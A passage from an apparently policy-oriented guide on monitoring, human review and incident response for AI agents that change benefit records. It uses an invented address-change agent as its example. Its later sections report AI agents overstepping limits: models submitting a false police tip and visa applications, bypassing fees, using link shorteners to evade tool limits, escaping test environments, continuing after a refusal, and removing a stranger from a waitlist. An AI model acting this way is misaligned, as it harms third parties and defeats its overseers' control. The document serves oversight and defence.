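| Situation | Alerts a month | Real errors among them | Errors missed |
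|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer, 0.5% of actions wrong | 488 | 90 (18%) | 10 |
| Less sensitive reviewer, 0.5% wrong | About 170 | 70 (41%) | 30 |
| Original reviewer, 0.1% wrong | 418 | 18 (4%) | 2 |

The less sensitive reviewer saves staff from opening more than 300 alerts a month, but lets 20 more errors through. That might be reasonable for claimants paid by bank transfer but reckless for those paid by cheque, so the office could use a different setting for each group. A better agent reduces staff's work less than a manager might expect. In the last row, the agent makes 80% fewer mistakes, but the number of alerts falls by only 14%, and 96% of them are false.

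Even when a reviewer is good, as few as 4% of its alerts may be real. But caseworkers who open 25 alerts to find one mistake may stop looking carefully, and the office will then catch fewer than the 90% of mistakes that the reviewer detects.

### Random samples checked by people

Alerts don't show what the reviewer missed, so staff also need to check some of the actions it cleared, but a modest check will usually find nothing. In the original example, the reviewer clears 19,512 actions, of which ten are wrong. A random check of 400 would miss all ten about 81% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to check about 5,050.

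A manager could easily misread a random check that finds no errors. Even if 400 cleared cases contain none, all 19,512 could contain up to about 145, more than the reviewer caught. Estimating what the reviewer misses therefore takes less work with planted mistakes, but the random check may reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

A separate random sample of all the agent's actions, flagged or not, measures its overall error rate. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, the office needs to review about 600, as in the pre-launch tests, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

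Finding an error is much easier than measuring the error rate. A sample of 600 would contain three errors on average, but a sample with exactly three is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 1.5%. The office would also struggle to notice a change. If it raised an alarm whenever a monthly sample contained seven or more errors, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary months. If the true error rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the office would still miss the change in the first month about 60% of the time.

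Combining three months' samples makes the doubling easier to detect. The office would expect nine errors in 1,800 cases at the old rate and 18 at the new one. With an alarm set at 16 errors, it would notice the doubling about 71% of the time, and false alarms would be slightly rarer than before. But by then, about 300 extra claimants would have had the wrong address. Alerts from rules and baselines catch sudden problems much faster.

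Small groups, such as claimants in shelters, still need separate samples. In a hypothetical office where these claimants account for 400 cases a month, or 2% of the total, staff could check 200 of those cases and weight the results at 2% when calculating the overall rate.

All of this assumes that the people checking a case can find the right answer. Rao and colleagues report that right answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A caseworker can compare an address with a tenancy agreement, but she may have to wait for a returned letter to learn that the claimant never lived there.

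### Repeated tests after a model update

When a supplier replaces the model, the office should rerun its pre-launch tests before using the new version on real records. It should compare the results case by case as well as in total. For example, the old model might pass 294 of 300 cases and the new one 295 (invented figures). The new total is slightly better, but the five failures might all be handwritten notes from landlords that the old model got right. The office could then adopt the new model for typed documents only.

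Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, made a similar point to NIST in March 2026, writing that accuracy alone was "insufficient for characterizing AI system behavior". Two versions with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they handle the same case, so the office should run each important case several times with both versions.

Running a small set of fixed cases in the test system every morning may reveal an unannounced update. The results can also show whether a fault lies in the model or in the incoming requests. If the agent still passes the fixed cases while its error rate on real requests rises, the requests have probably changed. For instance, claimants may have started to send a new kind of tenancy agreement.

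Shared test sets could spare agencies some of this work. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of questions that citizens might ask the government. It plans to refresh the questions and expand the software so that others can keep checking models over time. The benchmark would suit an office with a chatbot that answers questions, but the benefits office needs test cases in which the agent reads a document and changes a record.

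The office should regularly replace some of the old cases with recent requests that staff have checked, because old cases can't reveal a new kind of failure.

### Complaints and appeals

A claimant can catch a false address that every other check misses, because she knows where she lives. If a thief sends a convincing forged document with a new address, the agent may accept it, the automated reviewer may confirm that the address matches the document, and a caseworker may agree with both, but the claimant will notice that her cheque hasn't come.

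However, many people don't complain. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can. One workshop participant said people would ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people would answer them. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often the agent is wrong, and a lack of complaints from one group of claimants doesn't show that the agent serves them well.

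If one in ten affected claimants complains (an invented figure), a hundred errors a month will lead to about ten complaints. If errors rise by half, complaints will rise to about 15, but chance alone would produce 15 or more in about 8% of ordinary months. The office will learn more by reading each complaint, finding the log entry and looking for other cases with the same cause. If the agent misread a landlord's handwritten seven as a one, staff can search for other addresses written by that landlord.

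The office can also make it easier for claimants to object. After each address change, it could send a text about the change to the phone number already on file, without giving the new address. Someone who never asked for a change could reply before the next payment. Returned letters and successful appeals belong in the same monitoring system, because otherwise the post room may know about a problem weeks before the programme owner does.

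### A working system: GOV.UK Chat

The UK government has published an unusually detailed account of how it monitors GOV.UK Chat, a live AI service that answers questions using guidance from the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that week, though they have to opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

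GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot and, unlike the address agent, doesn't make decisions or take actions for users, according to the official record (*GOV.UK Chat*) that the UK's technology department, DSIT, published in October 2025. But GDS combines several of the techniques that the benefits office would need.

The system first checks each question against fixed patterns. If the question contains something that looks like an email address, phone number or card number, the system rejects it and tells the user why. Names and street addresses have no such pattern and may get through. A language model then drafts an answer, and a second language model step checks the draft's tone and quality and whether it gives advice it shouldn't. The user sees the answer only if it passes. The system stores questions and answers for 12 months, and members of the GDS team can examine them. The record describes a trial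 with at most 2,000 users, so some details may have changed since.

GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes three kinds of evaluation. Automated tests check each new version against questions with known answers, partly using language models as judges. Experts read the conversation logs and look for problems. Software also monitors the live service and flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. GDS found that looking closely at answers, and not just at metrics, led to real improvements.

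GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the measured accuracy of the chatbot's answers rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. The pilots also included a manual review of more than 1,000 questions and answers, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If the address agent handled 20,000 requests a month (an invented volume), it would get 2,000 of them wrong at 90% accuracy. More errors are tolerable in a chatbot because it links to its sources and users can check an answer before acting on it, whereas an error in an address change is already in the record.

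These accounts describe how the live monitoring works but don't report how many answers it flags, what share of those flags are correct, or how many bad answers people find only later. An agency could copy the design but couldn't use it to estimate its own workload.

No public body appears to have published such figures for an agent that changes people's records. CSA Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes a related project in which Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents for social assistance, among other tasks, but they did so in a sandbox and did not monitor a live service. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* describes a shared platform that gives Singapore's agencies tools for safety testing and governance, which could spare each agency from building its own.

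NIST has also started work on its own agent that helps add standard details to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of software flaws. NIST's *The Development of an AI Agent Enrichment Workflow* announced a webinar for 17 September 2026 on the problems the team had found and its early results, and the recording and slides are now public. A vulnerability database is a good place to learn because outside security specialists use the entries and can notice errors. The benefits office's records are private, so the claimant is the only outsider who could notice most of its mistakes.

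## Keeping human review workable

In October 2026, two federal officials at a Washington conference disagreed about whether people should approve what AI agents do (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, supported it.

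Rojas has a staffing problem because USDA lost nearly 27% of its workforce between September 2024 and December 2025. He also wants firm limits on agents, which still work when staff are tired. Agents would have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would run without a person only if the agency had a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal network and the outside world. Staff would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

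USDA may not meet all of his conditions yet. In May 2026, the department's inspector general concluded in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* that USDA had not fully implemented cybersecurity and governance controls in its AI systems. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* adds that USDA had missed White House deadlines for a generative AI policy and for minimum safeguards on high-impact systems.

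Phogat warned that AI could make protections that agencies consider extremely secure "meaningless". If he is right, that would weaken Rojas's plan, which depends on such protections. Phogat also compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, and said that whoever does so is "still responsible for the consequences". That supports naming an accountable person, but a person can be responsible for an action without having checked it. Will doesn't report how Phogat would staff the checks.

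Officials elsewhere are divided too. The Transportation Department's unit for truck and bus safety handles about 500,000 inspections a year, and its technology chief, Ankur Saini, said that with people in the loop "your human will always be your limiting factor". FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* also quotes a Medicare official, Tiffany Swygert, who said "we are never going to replace humans". The two statements are compatible, since an agency could keep every caseworker and still let an agent correct a flat number on its own. Saini proposed handing over only "benign decisions". Agencies can therefore focus on which actions need a person, and when.

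### What review costs

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office needs six minutes to open the form and the tenancy agreement, compare them and decide (all the figures in this example are invented). Approving all 20,000 actions would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about twelve full-time staff. Checking only the 488 alerts from the automated reviewer would take about 49 hours.

If an office requires approval for everything but assigns one caseworker to do it, she has 30 seconds for each case. She can't read a tenancy agreement properly in that time, so she will approve most cases unread, and the log will still record 20,000 human approvals.

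The agent's help may not give reviewers the time they lack either. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The tool drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and the adjudicators edited them. All eight called it useful, but on average they finished only four seconds sooner with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. On complex cases, the time spent editing cancelled out the time saved on drafting.

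### How often people catch mistakes

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. It involved 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, and 94 of them saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers controlled how many of these suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, and suggestions raised the average by 21 percentage points.

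Wrong suggestions, however, caused caseworkers to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion cut this by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers could answer alone, accuracy fell by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, almost zero.

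The caseworkers also rejected some good advice, so they got only 65% of hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Telling staff to be more suspicious could make this worse. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the concern that overseers may overcorrect, which could harm the people affected by their decisions.

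Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, but a caseworker in the benefits office can open the tenancy agreement. The office could have her type the address from the agreement before she sees the agent's version, and software would then compare the two. This takes longer than clicking "accept", but the agent's answer can't influence her reading of the agreement.

Expertise offers only limited protection against faulty AI output. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. The European Commission tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that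 they were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that these participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway.

### What the approval screen shows

Other experiments tested approval of agents' actions directly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 actions, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent filled an ordinarily named file with raw invoice rows and, several steps later, asked to send it to the auditor. The request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew the file's history.

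The volunteers worked with one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

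Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen may be better still, but its advantage over the full log could be due to chance, and the participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Even so, the first row gives agencies reason to avoid approval screens that show little more than "Update address?". A better screen would show the old and new addresses, the relevant part of the tenancy agreement and the date of the next cheque. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

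Suppose caseworkers did as well as the volunteers who saw the full log, stopping 67.5% of unsafe actions and wrongly refusing 12.5% of safe ones. In the invented example, 100 of the 20,000 address changes are wrong. Caseworkers who spent the 2,000 hours checking every change would catch about 68 of those errors, but they would also refuse nearly 2,500 correct changes. If they checked only the 488 alerts, they would catch about 61 of the 90 real errors among them and refuse about 50 correct changes. Checking the remaining changes would take another 1,951 hours and catch about seven more errors.

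The numbers in practice would differ, partly because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Caseworkers who find something wrong in only one case out of 200 would probably refuse fewer requests overall, including fewer of those with errors.

### Fatigue and approval by habit

People can stop reading prompts when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents that work on users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Managers shouldn't take a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust in the agent, since *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

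Reviewers who get fewer prompts don't necessarily consider each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group saw only ten actions that an AI model passed on, including all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. The difference could be due to chance.

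A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Yan assigned some of this group later and not at random, which weakens the comparison. The result is still another reason for the benefits office to deny its agent permission to change bank details rather than rely on approval.

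Over time, staff may also lose the skill review depends on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI wears down the judgement overseers need, and that developers and employers should design for this. A caseworker who hasn't processed an address change herself for two years may no longer recognise a forged agreement.

All of this evidence is limited because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Participants in these experiments had no backlog or angry claimants to deal with, and their answers did not affect anyone's ability to pay rent.

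### Choosing a method of review

An office has five main options. The hours in the table are invented. They assume the same six minutes a case, and that 1,000 of the 20,000 requests come from claimants who get cheques.

| Method | Hours a month | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 2,000 | Short trials and small numbers of irreversible actions | Staff stop reading |
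| Approval above a risk threshold | 100 (cheque cases) | Irreversible or costly actions | Errors below the threshold get through |
| Approval of unusual cases | 49 (488 alerts) | Reversible actions with recognisable warning signs | The automated reviewer misses some errors |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | 167 (one full-time supervisor) | Long jobs in which damage builds up | People can't follow a fast agent |
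| Review afterwards | 60 (600 random cases) | Reversible actions | The harm may already be done |

Supervision suits the address agent badly. With 900 requests in an eight-hour day (also an invented figure), a new case arrives every 32 seconds, and the supervisor would see a wrong address only after the agent had entered it. Supervision would work better for an agent that moves 50,000 old records to a new database over a weekend. If the first few hundred come out garbled, the supervisor can stop the agent before it gets to the rest.

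A person has to approve an irreversible action beforehand, or the agent shouldn't have permission to take it. For reversible actions, the office can mostly rely on alerts and random checks. But many actions are reversible only for a while. Staff can correct an address in seconds until the office posts a cheque to it. If the office waited three days before using a new address for cheques, caseworkers could check the change after the agent made it but before a cheque went out. The wait would inconvenience claimants who have just moved, so the office would need to let caseworkers approve urgent exceptions.

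Thresholds can also cover far more cases than intended. The office requires a caseworker to approve every letter with personal details. If the agent sends such a letter after each address change, the rule covers all 20,000 cases and brings back the 2,000 hours of review. Sending a standard notice with no case details would avoid this.

The office can approve the cheque cases, check the alerts and review a random sample. Together, these would take about 209 hours a month, or slightly less because some alerts will concern cheques. That is a little more than one full-time caseworker's hours, which Rojas and Phogat could perhaps both accept.

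Needing much more human help than this can be a sign that the agent isn't ready. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees data protection in EU institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) advises organisations to deal with the risks before launching a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

### Where the law requires a human decision

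The law may rule out some of these options. In the United Kingdom, rules in force since 5 February 2026 make it easier to automate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts approving or refusing a benefit as a significant decision. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), such a decision is solely automated unless there is meaningful human involvement. For the involvement to be meaningful, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must consider the relevant facts of each case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

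A UK office that has caseworkers approve only unusual cases is therefore making the rest of its significant decisions automatically. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, it may do so but has to provide safeguards, which include letting people ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. The draft also describes extra restrictions on automated decisions that use special categories of data, such as health records, so automating decisions about a disability benefit would need particular care.

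Correcting a flat number is probably not a significant decision, but refusing a change of address could be if the claimant loses her payment as a result. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't confidently tell who will be significantly affected.

Token human approval doesn't satisfy EU law. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that a decision is still solely automated if somebody routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them. In the United States, M-25-21's rules on oversight and appeals for high-impact AI don't require a person to approve each action, but an office would still have to check the laws governing the benefit it administers.

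### Testing whether review is real

The most direct test is to plant errors. Over three months, the benefits office could slip 50 wrong address changes into its caseworkers' normal queue and use software to block any they approve from taking effect. If the caseworkers catch 40, their detection rate is 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90% (invented figures). The EDPS checklist recommends introducing such errors regularly and recording both accuracy and speed, provided the errors don't harm anyone or disrupt the work. The checklist is guidance and gives no evidence of how well its measures work.

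The planted errors should appear on ordinary days, because people may work better in a test. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues asked quality-assurance staff to compare questionnaires without knowing who had written them. The staff preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average, had less time pressure, or taken more care because they were in a trial. Similarly, a test on a quiet afternoon with a manager in the room could make a caseworker's normal reviewing look better than it is.

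Time per decision is easier to collect. If a caseworker approves 200 changes in an hour, she spends an average of 18 seconds on each, and the log can show whether she opened the tenancy agreements. A very short time is good evidence that she isn't checking, but taking longer is poor evidence of careful review. In Hossain's experiment, volunteers who used the full log took longer than those with the consequence screen but approved more unsafe actions.

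Even reviewers who visibly put in effort can miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In the benefits office, a caseworker might carefully compare the address with the agreement and never check whether the landlord exists.

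To interpret an override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that a caseworker rejects, the office needs to know how often the agent is wrong. If 0.5% of proposals are wrong, a caseworker who approves everything in a batch of 2,000 has probably missed about ten errors. The chance that the batch contained none is less than one in 20,000. In the invented example, about 18% of alerts are real, so a caseworker checking alerts should reject roughly that share. If she rejects half, she is refusing many correct changes, and some of those claimants will miss their post.

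Caseworkers also need the power to say no to the system. The EDPS checklist calls for a written right to override it, authority to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal, and a maximum workload per shift. At six minutes a case, the benefits office can ask each caseworker for at most ten cases an hour. If a manager sets a target of 40, the right to override won't help much, because caseworkers won't have time to use it. The checklist also recommends periodically testing staff without the system's help, which would show whether their skills are fading.

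A refusal must also stop the action. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The benefits office can test this by having a caseworker refuse a proposed address change, then checking the address in the claimant's record after the agent finishes the case.

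## Stopping an agent and reporting what went wrong

A caseworker who refuses a wrong address change protects only that claimant. If the agent is making the same mistake in other cases, the office has to pause the agent, withdraw its credentials, keep the logs, find every affected case, reverse the wrong changes, notify the people affected, find the cause and decide whether to restart the agent.

Suppose the benefits office's supplier replaces the agent's model on the evening of Monday 2 November (the whole example is invented). Some claimants leave their claimant number off the form, so the agent searches for them by name. When several people had the same name, the old model compared their dates of birth, but the new one often takes the first record on the list. The agent's permissions don't stop it from changing the wrong person's record, because they cover whichever record it has identified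 as the claimant's. The automated reviewer clears the changes because the names match.

The office texts claimants after every address change. At 10:10 on Thursday, two claimants reply that they never asked for a change, and a caseworker finds that each shares a name with someone who has just moved.

### Pausing the agent and keeping the evidence

The caseworker should be able to pause the agent without asking anybody. If the alarm is false, an hour's pause delays about 110 requests by an hour. The pause should also cover any sub-agents and pending address changes.

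Software can also pause an agent, which helps at night. After incidents in 2026, the AI company Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The benefits office could set its own trigger for a pause, such as three claimants in one day denying that they asked for a change.

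A pause works only if the software running the agent implements it. Withdrawing the agent's credentials adds a second barrier, because the claimant database should then reject its requests. The security officer should test this by attempting a change from the agent's account. If the database checks permission only at start-up, the agent may be able to continue working.

If the agent is partway through changing a claimant's address, it makes sense to pause it first, so that it can finish the request. Cutting off its access at that point might leave the new address saved but the text warning the claimant unsent. If somebody has stolen the agent's credentials, the office should withdraw them first, since pausing the agent won't stop the thief.

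The office should also consider pausing other agents that use the new model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a similar step after disclosing three incidents in July, pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests.

Before anyone corrects a record, the office should suspend deletion of the logs and ask the supplier to keep its own logs and both versions of the model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced agents, and it lists collecting evidence ahead of shutting down the activity. The order may not be deliberate, but shutting an agent down can erase the text it was working from, so the pause function should save that text first.

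### Finding and helping everyone affected

The agent has handled 2,000 requests since the update. A simple program compares the date of birth on each form with the one in the record the agent changed, and finds 34 mismatches. Each mistake affects two people, one who now has a stranger's address on her record and another who asked for a change that never happened. So the office has 68 people to help, only two of whom have contacted it.

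A quick first search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. The company found three, but its search had left out a set of relevant records. It noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and no further cases of similar severity were found.

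The benefits office can likewise start with the 2,000 requests, to help people quickly, and then check requests from the several weeks before the update. If the same mistake appears in those earlier requests, the update isn't the whole explanation.

Staff or ordinary software, not the agent, should make the corrections. They restore the 34 old addresses from the log, after checking that none of these claimants has since moved, and enter the 34 changes that people actually requested. Three of the wrongly changed records belong to claimants paid by cheque. Caseworkers had approved those changes because the screen showed a matching name. Two cheques are still in the building, and the office cancels and reissues the third. The office cannot recall the eleven letters that have reached the wrong households.

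The office should restore the addresses before writing to people, so that the apologies don't go to the wrong homes. But it should immediately phone anyone who is missing a cheque or whose file mentions a violent former partner. It should tell each person what happened, what a stranger may have seen, what the office has done and whom to call. The message mustn't identify the other claimant, which takes some care when the two have the same name.

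### Finding the cause and restarting

An auditor reruns the 34 failed cases in the test system. The old model gets all of them right and the new one repeats most of its mistakes, so the update is part of the cause. But blaming the model alone would leave the office exposed to similar failures after the next update. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in how the people, software and rules work together.

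The auditor might then ask why the new model went live before anyone repeated the pre-launch tests, which included claimants with the same name, why the form accepts a blank claimant number, and why the update tool saved an address when the dates of birth didn't match. The best repair is to make the tool refuse the change and send the case to a caseworker if the dates differ, because that will work with any model.

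The programme owner decides whether to restart, using test results from somebody who didn't build the repair. Going back to the old model is probably quickest if the supplier still offers it. To keep the new model, the office needs fresh test cases. Suppose about 800 requests a month involve a shared name and no claimant number. If the agent handles 80 such cases without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or about 29 wrong records a month. Before restarting, the office should therefore also confirm that the repaired tool blocks a deliberate mismatch.

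### Named people and rehearsals

In ServiceNow's survey, only 29% of executives had a documented procedure for shutting an agent down. Even with one, the shutdown can fail if everyone assumes someone else will do it. Naming a person makes it clear to her that she has the job and the authority to do it. She also needs a deputy for evenings and holidays. The table shows how the benefits office might assign the work and what a rehearsal could reveal.

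| Step | Person responsible | Problem a rehearsal might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Caseworker who spots the problem; duty manager at night | Changes already in the queue still take effect |
| Withdraw credentials | Security officer | The database accepts the old key for another hour |
| Keep the logs | Records officer | The supplier deletes its copy after seven days |
| Find everyone affected | Data analyst | Nobody can search the log by model version |
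| Reverse the actions | Payments manager | Staff can't stop a cheque after 4 p.m. |
| Tell people | Head of claimant services | Many records have no phone number |
| Find the cause | Auditor from outside the agent's team | The old model is no longer available |
| Decide whether to restart | Programme owner | Nobody has written down the conditions |

Staff have to press the button, try the old key and search the log, first in the test system and later, briefly, in the live service, because reading the plan aloud in a meeting would reveal few of these problems.

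### When stopping the agent interrupts the service

The office receives about 900 address requests each working day. Handling them by hand, at six minutes each, would take 90 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 11 caseworkers. If the office moved those caseworkers to other jobs when it introduced the agent, it can still pause the agent in seconds, but it won't have the staff to do the agent's work.

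The office can still protect the people most at risk. About 45 of the daily requests come from claimants paid by cheque, and one caseworker can handle those in four and a half hours. The rest can wait a few days if the form warns people of the delay. The office should also suspend penalties for unanswered letters, so that nobody loses a benefit because a letter went to an old address.

Alternatively, staff could keep the agent working only on forms that include a claimant number. The six cyber-security agencies call this kind of partial operation "graceful degradation". This is reasonable once staff have checked that those requests are unaffected, but risky in the first hour, when they know about only two complaints.

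Sometimes the office won't choose when the agent stops. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, disabled worldwide in a dispute over a security flaw. An office whose agent depended on one of those models would have needed its manual procedure or a second model it had already tested.

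### A company's agents on government websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of these sites, but the agents were Anthropic's own and no public body had deployed them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee requirement on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits.

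*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application.

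The Philadelphia case began on 18 July. Anthropic had asked its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip that read "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

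The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, so the company took 81 days to detect and report it. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

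Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police and State Department accounts support this for those two cases. For most of the others, outsiders have little to check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

*Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an AFP report that the Philadelphia model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The first four prohibitions don't cover a false tip, and the model had to judge for itself whether the tip was destructive. A technical block on submitting any form would have been safer. Similarly, if the benefits office's test database goes down, its agent shouldn't be able to reach the real one. The office also has to detect mistakes sooner, because a claimant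 paid monthly could miss two or three cheques in 81 days.

Public bodies also receive what other people's agents send, and they can't count on the agents' owners to warn them. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported such incidents in September. The incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

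An agency therefore needs its own checks on what it receives. The benefits office can ask people to log in before they change an address, and confirm the change through the phone number on file. This is harder for a police force, because real witnesses may also leave their names blank. Its spam filter may have worked this time, but a filter strict enough to stop every invented tip would probably discard some true ones.

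A smaller case in Australia shows how an agent can harm someone unconnected to its owner. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice on 11 August about an ABC News report from the day before. A user's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the agent couldn't reverse. The agency recommends human approval and monitoring, particularly where an agent's actions may affect other users. It also tells organisations to scan their online services for weaknesses and authenticate users properly, which a council with a housing waiting list has more reason to do than a gym.

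### Incidents with governments' own agents

Few incidents involving government-deployed agents are public, and none of the well-documented ones involves a live public service. The closest case is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report in August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

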